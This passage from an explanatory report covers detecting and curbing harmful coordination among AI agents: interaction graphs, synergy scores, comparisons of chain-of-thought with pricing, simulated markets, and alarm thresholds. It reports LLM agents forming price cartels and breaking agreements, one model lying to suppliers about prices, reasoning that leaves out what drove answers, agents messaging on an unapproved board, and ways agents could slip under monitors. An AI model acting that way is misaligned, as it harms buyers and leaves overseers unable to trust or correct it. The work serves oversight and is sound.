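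Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. That fits Hall's statement from the previous October, which was about how firms were using AI then, not what might happen if agents controlled more of the trading.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a talk listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Later that month, Hall's committee examined what could happen if many agents responded to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

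In the United States, too, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI trading could lead to herding and market manipulation. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that 87% of the people the Fed surveyed named AI as a significant risk to financial stability. Their worries included cyberattacks and a broad fall in share prices set off by slowing AI earnings, so the figure gives little indication of how many expected trading agents to act alike.

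## What agents' messages and stated reasoning reveal

An investigator can measure prices, orders and users' tastes whatever software the agents run on. LLM agents may also leave messages in plain language and reasoning written out before they act, whereas a Q-learning program stores a table of numbers. The messages and reasoning can show who contacts whom, what the agents say and how each one explains its choices.

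### Who contacts whom

An analyst can draw an *interaction graph* from a week of logs by marking a point for each agent and linking any two that exchanged more than a few messages. Agents can also communicate through a shared file or message board, so the analyst should link an agent to any other whose posts it reads. Redrawing the graph every week shows how the links change.

Counting each agent's links identifies *hubs*, the agents with far more contacts than the rest. An agent's *clustering coefficient* is the share of pairs among its contacts that are linked to each other. Four contacts form six pairs, so if three of those pairs are linked, the coefficient is 0.5.

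Suppose 20 sellers' agents on a marketplace each exchange 100 messages a week with a delivery agent and none with each other. Then six of them start messaging each other, and each pair exchanges ten messages a week.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per week | 2,000 | 2,150 |
| Links | 20 | 35 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0 | 0.29 |

Traffic rises by only 7.5%, which an ordinary busy week could explain, but the new cluster is easy to see in the graph. If the six agents had contacted a shared pricing adviser instead of each other, the clustering coefficient would have stayed at 0 and the adviser would have appeared as a new hub. That pattern would resemble the one alleged in the RealPage case, where landlords sent data to a common supplier.

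A sudden rise in message traffic is most worrying when nothing in the business explains it, so an analyst should compare the number of messages with the number of orders. Such a rise doesn't prove harm, since sellers might, for example, be arranging to share a van.

Agents can also communicate where nobody expects it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 test agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. Logs that cover only approved channels would miss these exchanges.

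### A network that may or may not have formed by itself

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) maps 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a network that gives AI agents addresses and encrypted connections. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for autonomous agents. Two agents must approve each other before they can exchange messages, and a central registry stores the approvals. Calin used these approvals as the links in the graph, so two linked agents may never have exchanged a message.

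On 11 February 2026 the registry listed 1,567 links between different agents, or about five per agent. The best-connected agent had 39. One connected group contained 412 agents, and 66 agents had no link to any other. The average clustering coefficient was 0.373, about 47 times what random links would produce.

Calin concludes that nobody designed this structure, and says the agents found the network, installed the software and chose their contacts without human direction. The data show that the structure exists but provide little evidence of how it arose.

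Calin's company, Vulture Labs, built and runs the network. The paper includes no installation records to support the claim that agents joined by themselves, and it acknowledges that people deployed a minority of the agents, which look the same as the others in the data.

A set-up script could have produced some of the patterns. Agents with neighbouring addresses were often linked, and the registry assigns addresses in order of arrival. Calin compares this to people befriending their neighbours, but an operator who started a batch of agents together could have linked them automatically. If a script linked ten new agents to each other, all ten would have a clustering coefficient of 1 even though none of them chose its links. In the network, 62 agents had a coefficient of 1.

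401 agents had approved themselves as contacts. Calin suggests that a script may have given them a list of contacts that included their own address. The comparison with random links doesn't show whether agents chose their contacts freely or a script supplied them, because both would produce far more clustering than chance.

Records of when each link formed would help distinguish scripted links from independently chosen ones. Links that formed in a fixed order within seconds of registration would suggest a script, while links that formed after weeks of varied contact would make independent choice more plausible. Calin had data from only one point in time and recommends recording when links form in future.

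The study shows that an analyst can find hubs without reading any messages. Only three agents had more than 25 links, and the one with 39 had declared no function. A monitor could start by asking that agent's operator what the agent does.

### Acting together without saying so

Reading the messages would settle many questions that a graph leaves open, such as whether the six sellers' agents are discussing deliveries or prices. But the pricing agents in earlier experiments kept prices high without exchanging any messages, so an absence of suspicious messages doesn't show that agents are acting independently. An analyst can also look for coordination in the agents' successive answers or actions.

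One approach uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish information available from only one agent's behaviour, information available equally well from several agents' behaviour, and information available only from considering the agents together. They call the last kind *synergy* and treat it as the sign of emergent behaviour.

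A simple score compares how well the group's present state predicts its next one with how well the members' separate actions do:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ describes the whole group in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is what agent k did in that round. A score above zero means the group's state contains information about its future that the agents' separate actions don't.

Suppose two trading agents each buy on half of all days and sell on the others, apparently at random. They trade in the same direction on odd days and in opposite directions on even days. If V records whether their directions match, today's V predicts tomorrow's perfectly, which gives one bit of information. Neither agent's trades alone predict tomorrow's V, so the score is 1.

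The same score can miss agents that behave identically. If ten copies of one agent all buy one day and sell the next, the direction of their total orders is again perfectly predictable. But each copy's action alone predicts it just as well, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A monitor therefore also needs a measure of similarity, such as residual correlation.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

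In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many others were playing. If all ten respond to the feedback the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so they need to settle into different roles.

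Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a character with a job and a personality. The third kept the characters and added advice to consider what the other agents might guess.

Positive scores can arise by chance, or because every agent reacts to the same feedback. Riedl therefore compared each group's score with scores from scrambled copies of its data, making some copies by rearranging short blocks of rounds and others by swapping guesses between agents within a round. As another check, Riedl removed the behaviour expected from simple programs that always guess the midpoint and don't coordinate.

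By the formula above, only about 3.5% of groups scored significantly higher than their scrambled copies at the 5% level, which is fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. Across all groups, however, typical scores were slightly above the scrambled level with every set of instructions, and statistical tests showed that this was unlikely to be chance. The score can therefore detect a weak tendency across hundreds of groups, but a monitor usually has only one network to judge.

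Riedl also used two narrower measures. One tested for synergy in how pairs of agents' guesses predicted their next guesses. The other measured how well any three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error.

| Instructions | Groups with significant synergy in pairs | Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No |
| With characters | 44% | No |
| With characters and advice to consider others | 18% | Yes |

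Advising agents to consider others made the groups more predictable, but it didn't significantly change how often they found the number. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles.

The findings also depended on technical choices. The main analysis classified each guess as either high or low. When Riedl used three categories and removed the behaviour expected from the simple programs, only groups advised to consider others still showed synergy in pairs. Three other large models gave broadly similar results to GPT-4.1, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. All the experiments used the same game.

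Riedl and Rosas explain that a full breakdown of the information becomes impractical with six or more agents, so analysts use pairs, triples or summary scores. The result depends on what analysts choose as the group's state and how far ahead they try to predict. For pricing agents, the average markup would be a sensible measure of the group's state because it relates directly to harm. Even then, a high score would show only coordination, and agents that coordinate deliveries well could score as high as agents that keep prices up.

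### Comparing stated reasons with actual prices

An LLM's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, seems a more direct source because a regulator could read an agent's statement that it wants to avoid competing. But the reasoning may leave out what drove the answer. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites earlier work in which hints influenced reasoning models' answers, but the models mentioned those hints less than 20% of the time.

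The paper's own experiments test whether accurate reasoning would be enough. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and six smaller open models in the same logit market as earlier pricing experiments. All sellers in a market used the same model. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its own last price, its rivals' last prices and its total profit so far, then reasoned step by step and set a price. One set of instructions told it to maximise long-run profit, and another added that lower prices might attract customers. Each model played 6–10 two-seller games, and every model except Gemma 9B also played six three-seller games.

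The researchers drew two maps of cause and effect for the two-seller games. To build the stated map, they had another LLM read the agents' reasoning and list the claims that one thing affected another, for example that a rival's price affected the agent's profit. They kept claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. They also checked the LLM's lists by hand for 40 pieces of reasoning. About 87% of the claims it listed were in the reasoning, and it found 93% of the claims that were there.

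The behavioural map was built from the numbers and included a link if past changes in one quantity helped predict another, or if a second statistical method found a connection. The comparison covered the agent's price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit. *Link agreement* combines how many links the maps share with how many of those links point in the same direction. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maps are identical, but for most models the published components are consistent with a minimum of about 0.17.

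With three sellers, the researchers used a simpler comparison. They counted a stated link when one seller's reasoning regularly mentioned another, and a behavioural link when one seller's past prices helped predict another's. Link agreement here is the number of links that are both stated and behavioural, divided by the number that are at least one of the two.

The researchers also classified the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was close. The *intent gap* measures how much the proportions of these labels differ between the reasoning and the prices, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

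| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Link agreement, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Link agreement, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
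| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 | −0.68 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 had the highest link agreement in both markets but still earned more than it would have under competition. Sonnet had the highest collusion index and one of the smallest intent gaps. Llama's reasoning matched its behaviour poorly, but its prices were often below cost. The accuracy of an agent's stated reasoning therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its prices are high or low.

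The published two-seller indexes are too high. Some rounds reached 1.16, although joint-maximum profit should give exactly 1. Lee and Park used 0.183 and 0.316 as the competitive and joint-maximum profits, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. With the correct figures, the index falls to about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku, and becomes slightly negative for Mistral. The three-seller benchmarks are nearly right, so the central finding about GPT-5 still holds. But the corrected indexes don't support the paper's conclusion that a third seller weakened collusion in all three commercial models, because GPT-5's index hardly changed and Haiku's rose.

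The link scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can earn part of a high score by stating the obvious, such as that its price affects its sales. Stricter rules about how often a claim must appear lowered most scores, and under one such rule Qwen-2.5 14B overtook GPT-5.

Sonnet's low agreement may partly reflect stable prices rather than misleading reasoning, because prices that barely move can't help predict anything. In the three-seller game that the paper plots, Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. GPT-5's prices went through a price war and a recovery, which gave the statistical test much more variation to use.

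Across the nine models, the researchers found no significant relationship between link agreement and the collusion index, but with so few models and only a few games each, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Results also varied widely between games. For example, Sonnet's collusion index in three-seller games with the profit-only instructions averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69 over three games.

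### Why honest reasoning can look harmless

A seller's agent might write that its rival has charged 1.90 for twenty rounds, that a cut would bring in more customers today but probably start a price war, and that it will therefore stay at 1.90. If every statement is true and the agent does what it wrote, neither a check for misleading reasoning nor a search for words such as "agreement" or "collude" would flag the message.

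The reasoning contains no admission of wrongdoing because tacit collusion is generally lawful. The harm is the difference between 1.90 and the competitive price of about 1.47, which the agent may never have calculated. A reader who doesn't know the competitive price can't tell this reasoning from a sensible wish to avoid selling at a loss.

Lee and Park conclude that reading the chain of thought can't be the only safeguard. Their experiments support this for monitoring that checks whether the reasoning is accurate. They did not ask a person or another LLM to judge from the reasoning whether the market was collusive, so it remains unclear how well an informed reader would detect collusion. They think a regulator could have recognised coordination in the Claude models' reasoning, because those models' stated intentions matched their prices.

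The small intent gaps are only weak evidence for that. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price count as neutral because their prices are equal. An agent whose reasoning sounds neutral would then show almost no gap, even if buyers were paying far too much.

The researchers recommend combining written reasoning with tests of actual prices. They also suggest giving an agent hypothetical prices from its rivals to see whether it acts on its stated reasons. If the agent in the example kept its price at 1.90 after its rival had cut to 1.50, fear of a price war would poorly explain its behaviour. Such tests take more computing, and an agent that recognises a test may change its reasoning.

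### What to log

Each method needs different records, and an ordinary log of messages covers only some of them.

| What the log records | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sender, recipient, time and size of every message, and each use of a shared file or board | Draw the interaction graph and find hidden routes |
| Each agent's operator, model version and start date, and who or what set up its contacts | Separate planned structure from structure that arose by itself |
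| Every action, with times from one clock, and the resulting prices or other outcomes | Measure coordination and similarity |
| The instructions, incoming data, saved notes and reasoning behind each action | Compare reasons with behaviour and rerun a decision under changed conditions |

The log should also record failed actions and changes to an agent's instructions, since either could explain a sudden change in behaviour. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the log. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth.

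Privacy limits how much of agents' messages and reasoning anyone can collect. On the Pilot Protocol, only the two agents in a conversation can read its contents, although the network can record addresses, times and message sizes. Calin cautions that even these details can be sensitive, because they reveal who deals with whom. Written reasoning may contain customers' details or a company's costs and plans. Collecting competing sellers' reasoning in one place would also pool their confidential pricing data, which could help them coordinate if it leaked.

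The other limit is the volume of text. If 1,000 agents each make a decision every hour and write 300 words of reasoning, they produce 7.2 million words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take 60 people working eight hours each. Another LLM could read everything, but it would make mistakes, as did the one that listed causal claims for Lee and Park. The work of comparing agents also grows quickly with the size of the network, since 626 agents form 195,625 pairs and about 40.7 million groups of three.

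Operators could log every agent's contacts, actions and outcomes, since these take up little space. They could store the full text of messages and reasoning on their own systems for a limited time, review a random sample, and preserve the rest only if a warning sign appears, such as a new hub or an unexplained price rise.

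## Setting alarm thresholds and choosing a response

A new hub or an unexplained price rise is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to decide on a response. A monitor first has to choose a baseline, detect a change from it, find the cause, and judge whether the change does harm. A poorly chosen baseline makes every later step unreliable. For example, if a marketplace compares today's margins with those from a period when its sellers' agents were already keeping prices high, it will find nothing wrong.

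### Simulated markets as baselines

Few live markets have a record of how they would have behaved without the agents. Researchers can use a simulation as a substitute, running the same market with different agents or with none.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with businesses' agents and place orders. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses. The researchers invented the customers, so they know what each one wants and can calculate the benefit:

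customer's benefit = value of the order if it includes everything requested (otherwise 0) − price paid

Researchers can calculate the highest total benefit a simulated market could produce, which no one can do for a live market. When customers' agents started with the three best-matching businesses, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that maximum. With an ordinary search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

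Two results show what such a baseline can reveal. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant that tracked only its orders would learn to reply faster instead of serving better food.

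Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, studies competition in simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at one location and can write to each other. The score doesn't reflect how they made the money, so the company also reads their emails, notes and reasoning.

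Inc. Russia describes a round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the cut the next day. Over the round, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

In the latest round, by contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, with an average final balance of $10,530, followed by Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930.

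A check only for cartels would have missed that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. To exclude honest mistakes, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

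Andon Labs' results show how quickly a simulated baseline can go out of date. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier Arena cartel, led by Opus 4.6, that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models did. The table adds figures for newer models, including some from other simulations that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* mentions.

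| Model | Simulation | Runs in which it proposed, joined or formed a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Other business simulations | 4 of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Other business simulations | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Arena | 0 of 4 |

The gap between the last two models is too large to be luck, but they faced different rivals, which may explain part of it. Four games are also too few to rule out occasional collusion. A model that joined a cartel in half of all games would still have about a 6% chance of joining none in four games.

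Models may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real business. The models knew they were in a simulation, and its management accepted complaints but never acted on them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

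Simulated profits can mislead too. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two and lost $503. Starting a business is harder than running a vending machine, but real customers are also harder to win than simulated ones.

A simulation is most useful for predicting which indicators should move, and in which direction, if something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with data from real use, and testing in stages that increase how much harm a failure could do. If the live market behaves differently from the simulated one, the operator should correct the simulation before using it to set an alarm.

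### Detecting a small, lasting change

Suppose a marketplace's sellers had an average margin of 20% during the baseline period, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from day to day. A margin of 22% is unremarkable on one day, but ten such days in a row are not. The *cumulative-sum rule*, a standard method in factory quality control, adds up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

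Here xₜ is the distance from the baseline in standard deviations, so a margin of 22% gives x = 1. S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. If margins stay one standard deviation above the baseline, S grows by an average of 0.5 a day and triggers an alarm after about ten days.

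The table compares this rule with a simpler one that raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. The comparison assumes that readings follow a bell curve and don't depend on each other.

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Average periods to an alarm, cumulative sum | Average periods to an alarm, single reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 940 | 740 |
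| 0.5 | 38 | 160 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

The cumulative sum finds small changes about four times faster, with fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold h to 4 would cut the time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from ten periods to eight, but false alarms would come about every 340 periods instead of every 940. False alarms would be even more frequent in most real markets, where a high price today makes a high price tomorrow more likely.

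A fixed baseline also becomes outdated because an agent network's surroundings keep changing. Sellers install new models, users get used to a new feed, and costs rise or fall. If margins settle one standard deviation higher for a harmless reason, such as better delivery that buyers are happy to pay for, the rule will raise another alarm about ten days after every reset.

Updating the baseline continuously causes the opposite problem. If margins rise by 0.002 standard deviations a day, after two years they will be about 1.5 standard deviations above where they started, but never more than about 0.09 above the average of the previous 90 days. A monitor that uses that average as its baseline will treat most of the harm as normal.

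The monitor can reduce both problems by keeping two baselines. A recent average helps catch sudden changes. To catch slow ones, the monitor needs a standard that the agents don't influence, such as a competitive price calculated from current costs or a holdout that the agents' effects don't reach.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms that are rare in any one market add up when a regulator watches many markets. If the regulator applied the cumulative-sum rule daily to 1,000 clusters of agents, such as the petrol stations in 1,000 towns, it would get about one false alarm a day.

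Suppose 10 of the 1,000 clusters are harmful, and a test catches 80% of harmful clusters with a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 8 of the 10 harmful clusters and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 14% of its alarms (8 of 58) will be correct.

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful clusters flagged | Harmless clusters flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
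|---|---|---|---|
| First test is positive | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Both tests are positive | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Either test is positive | 9.6 | 96.5 | 9% |

Requiring both tests removes 95% of the false alarms, but the regulator misses nearly four harmful clusters instead of two. It only needs to run the second test on the 58 clusters that the first one flagged, so that test can take more work per cluster, such as questioning copies of the sellers' programs.

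It is hard to make two tests independent. If the second test also wrongly flags half of the harmless clusters that the first one wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct rises only to about 21%. Two tests that both measure how similarly agents act would probably share many mistakes, because even ordinary bidders often move closely together. A price test and a test of the programs' responses have less in common, though both could fail if the regulator has misunderstood how the market works.

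How often an alarm is correct depends as much on the number of harmful clusters as on the quality of the test. If 100 of the 1,000 clusters were harmful, 64% of the alarms from the first test alone would be correct, compared with less than 2% if only one were harmful. A regulator seldom knows this number in advance, but can estimate it by fully investigating a random sample of clusters, including some that raised no alarm.

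The right threshold depends on what follows the alarm. If 14% of alarms are correct, acting on every one is worthwhile only when the benefit of stopping a harmful cluster is more than about seven times the cost of acting. Alarms this unreliable may justify asking sellers for their cost records, but probably not shutting down their agents. If 72% are correct, the benefit needs to be only 1.4 times the cost. A regulator could use a sensitive threshold for requesting information and a much stricter one for halting agents.

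### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that something changed, but the agents may not have caused it. The simplest check is to look at similar markets without such agents. If margins rose there too, a shortage or a rise in demand is a more likely cause. A randomised change to the agents, using one of the designs described earlier, gives stronger evidence.

An operator that saves its LLM agents' memory can also replay events. Fish and colleagues did this in their pricing experiments, according to Abdullah Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. They returned finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. The agent then charged significantly more, which shows that such notes can cause high prices rather than just accompany them.

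### Deciding whether a change is bad

Once the cause of a change is known, someone must still decide whether the change is acceptable. Reid and colleagues separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it, and leave that decision to each organisation because it depends on the situation and on how much risk the organisation is willing to take. This works less well when the people harmed are outside the organisation, because an operator's willingness to let others bear losses is a poor standard for what is acceptable.

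High prices are the easier case because everyone's gains and losses are in money. In the two-seller logit market, moving from the competitive price to the joint-maximum price raises the sellers' combined profit by about 0.23 per round and lowers buyers' benefit by about 0.39, using Lee's formula for that benefit. The change is bad overall even if sellers and buyers count equally.

Complaints are still an unreliable guide. In the Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for matching the $2.14 price, although Sol had broken their agreement first. An investigator who started from the complaint would have pursued Opus, whose price cut was helping buyers.

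Recommendation has no common unit of this kind, and the interests of users and creators can conflict. For example, users may enjoy a feed that ruins careful creators. A survey can include many people, but its result depends on how the surveyor combines their answers. If 80 users each gain 1 point of satisfaction and 20 each lose 6, most users approve of the change, yet average satisfaction falls by 0.4 points. Also surveying new users or a holdout group would help show whether people approve only because their tastes have already shifted.

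A panel of users, creators and sellers can hear evidence and discuss trade-offs that a survey question can't convey. But panels are slow and small. If 2% of users suffer most of the harm, a random panel of 25 people has a 60% chance of including none of them. The organiser can reserve seats for these users, but only after identifying them. Panels also depend on whoever prepares their evidence, often the operator.

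Setting a limit in advance avoids arguments about how bad a profitable change was. A marketplace might announce that it will review any product whose average price stays more than 10% above the estimated competitive price for four weeks. But sellers may keep prices 9% above the estimate, the estimate may be wrong, and nobody can set a limit for a harm they haven't thought of. OpenAI's release tests for its GPT-4o update did not include one for sycophancy.

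These methods work better together than alone. A breach of a fixed limit can start a review automatically, surveys can show who gains and who loses, and a panel can decide whether the loss is acceptable. The operator should give evidence but not have the final vote, because it often profits from the change under review.

### Changing the agents' instructions or incentives

The simplest response to high prices is to tell the agents to behave differently. The results vary so much between models that an untested instruction offers little assurance. The table combines three studies of the two-seller logit market. Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Prices are relative to the competitive level.

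| Model | Added instruction | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | +57% | −29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Warning that the market is monitored | +17% | +7% |
| Small reasoning model | Behaviour will be monitored | +13% | +10% |
| Small reasoning model | Thoughts will be monitored | +13% | +16% |
| Small reasoning model | Avoid collusion | +13% | +29% |

GPT-5-mini's new price was 1.04 against a unit cost of 1.00, and a business with rent to pay could not have survived on that margin. The small model almost reached the joint-maximum price after being told to avoid collusion, but its collusion index, which measures profit, fell from 0.44 to 0.19.

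*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares a warning with two other responses. One deducts expected damages from a seller's profit, in proportion to the chance that an authority would detect the high prices and the amount the seller has overcharged so far. The agents see their reduced profit but not the formula. The other response adds a third seller that charges random prices around the old competitive level. The index in this table measures price instead of profit.

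| Market | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |
| No intervention, different wording | 1.40 | −0.17 | 2 of 7 |

The last row deserves more attention than the study gives it. The agents in the first four rows were told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Those in the last row were encouraged to experiment aggressively and told that lower prices usually increase the number of units sold. This change of wording lowered prices more than the warning or the damages did. Sellers could adopt it easily but would have little reason to.

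Damages change what is profitable, so they don't rely on an agent's willingness to obey. But the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, which a real one does not. The third seller's effect came partly from ordinary competition, since having three sellers lowered the competitive price to about 1.38. A regulator also can't easily create a business just to disturb two others. The exact ranking of the responses is uncertain because the experiment used one model and seven runs per condition.

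Larger experiments in a different market support the case for penalties. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of LLM sellers decided how much of several products to supply, and could collude by dividing the products between them. A public rulebook listed forbidden patterns, penalties and ways to return to good standing. Software checked market results against the rulebook, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. With this system in place, severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6%. A ban written into the agents' instructions but not enforced brought no reliable improvement.

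### Limiting what agents see, mixing models, slowing down and halting

In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, hiding rivals' prices weakened coordination between identical agents but helped much less in mixed markets. But most shops have to show their prices to buyers, so a rival's agent can read them too.

Closing private message channels is more practical. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, every model tested used the channel to agree on price floors, and the agents took turns at profitable trades. The Arena's price agreements also depended on messages. But closing the channel would not affect agents that coordinate through prices alone, and a complete ban would also block useful messages. In Magentic Marketplace, for example, customers' agents had to ask businesses about prices and amenities. A marketplace could allow messages between buyers and sellers and block those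 between competing sellers.

The effect of mixing models is hard to predict without testing the mixture. In Lee's four-seller markets, replacing two of four DeepSeek agents with Gemini raised the collusion index from 0.24 to 0.73. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs from different suppliers colluded about as much as matched pairs. In Kohli's simulation of trading agents, varying the risk limits had a far larger effect than varying the model suppliers.

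Making price changes less frequent would delay older learning programs much more than LLM agents. Among Lee's LLM markets that settled, most did so within 30 rounds, which would take a month if sellers could change prices once a day.

Slower price changes would not make collusion unprofitable either. In the logit market, keeping prices high is worthwhile for a seller that values next-round profit at least 0.39 times as much as today's. A company that discounts future profit by 10% a year values next year's profit at 0.91 of today's, so sellers could sustain the high price even if they repriced only once a year.

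The better reason to slow agents down is to give the monitor time to detect a problem. If a marketplace measures margins weekly and needs ten readings to raise an alarm, agents that reprice every hour will have repriced 1,680 times by then. A recommender that retrains daily while its operator surveys users monthly has a similar delay. An operator can reduce the number of updates between measurements by measuring more often or updating less often.

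Halting the agents does not necessarily stop the harm. If a marketplace switches off its sellers' pricing agents and leaves their last prices in place, buyers keep paying too much. The marketplace needs a fallback price, such as cost plus a fixed margin. A news app can return to a chronological feed, but its readers will still be used to alarming stories. Switching off trading agents can remove buyers as well as sellers from the market.

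None of these pricing experiments tested a halt, so the evidence comes from other settings. Prices began to recover soon after the five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash, and OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update quickly because it still had the previous version. An operator should therefore prepare and test a fallback in advance. While the cause is uncertain, the operator can start with steps that are easy to undo, such as returning one group of agents to an earlier version.

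### When an indicator becomes a target

Once an indicator triggers penalties, agents and their operators have a reason to improve the indicator instead of the conditions it measures. Facebook's points for meaningful interactions had this weakness because hostile comments earned as many points as friendly ones. The cumulative-sum rule has a similar gap, because a seller that could hold its margin steady at half a standard deviation above the baseline would keep S at zero forever. Sellers facing a price limit could also move part of the price into delivery fees.

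Operators can reduce this risk by keeping alarm indicators out of the agents' training and instructions. A regulator can also change its screening tests from time to time and compare their results with those of random investigations. If fewer clusters trigger the alarm but the random investigations find as much harm as before, sellers have probably adapted to the test.

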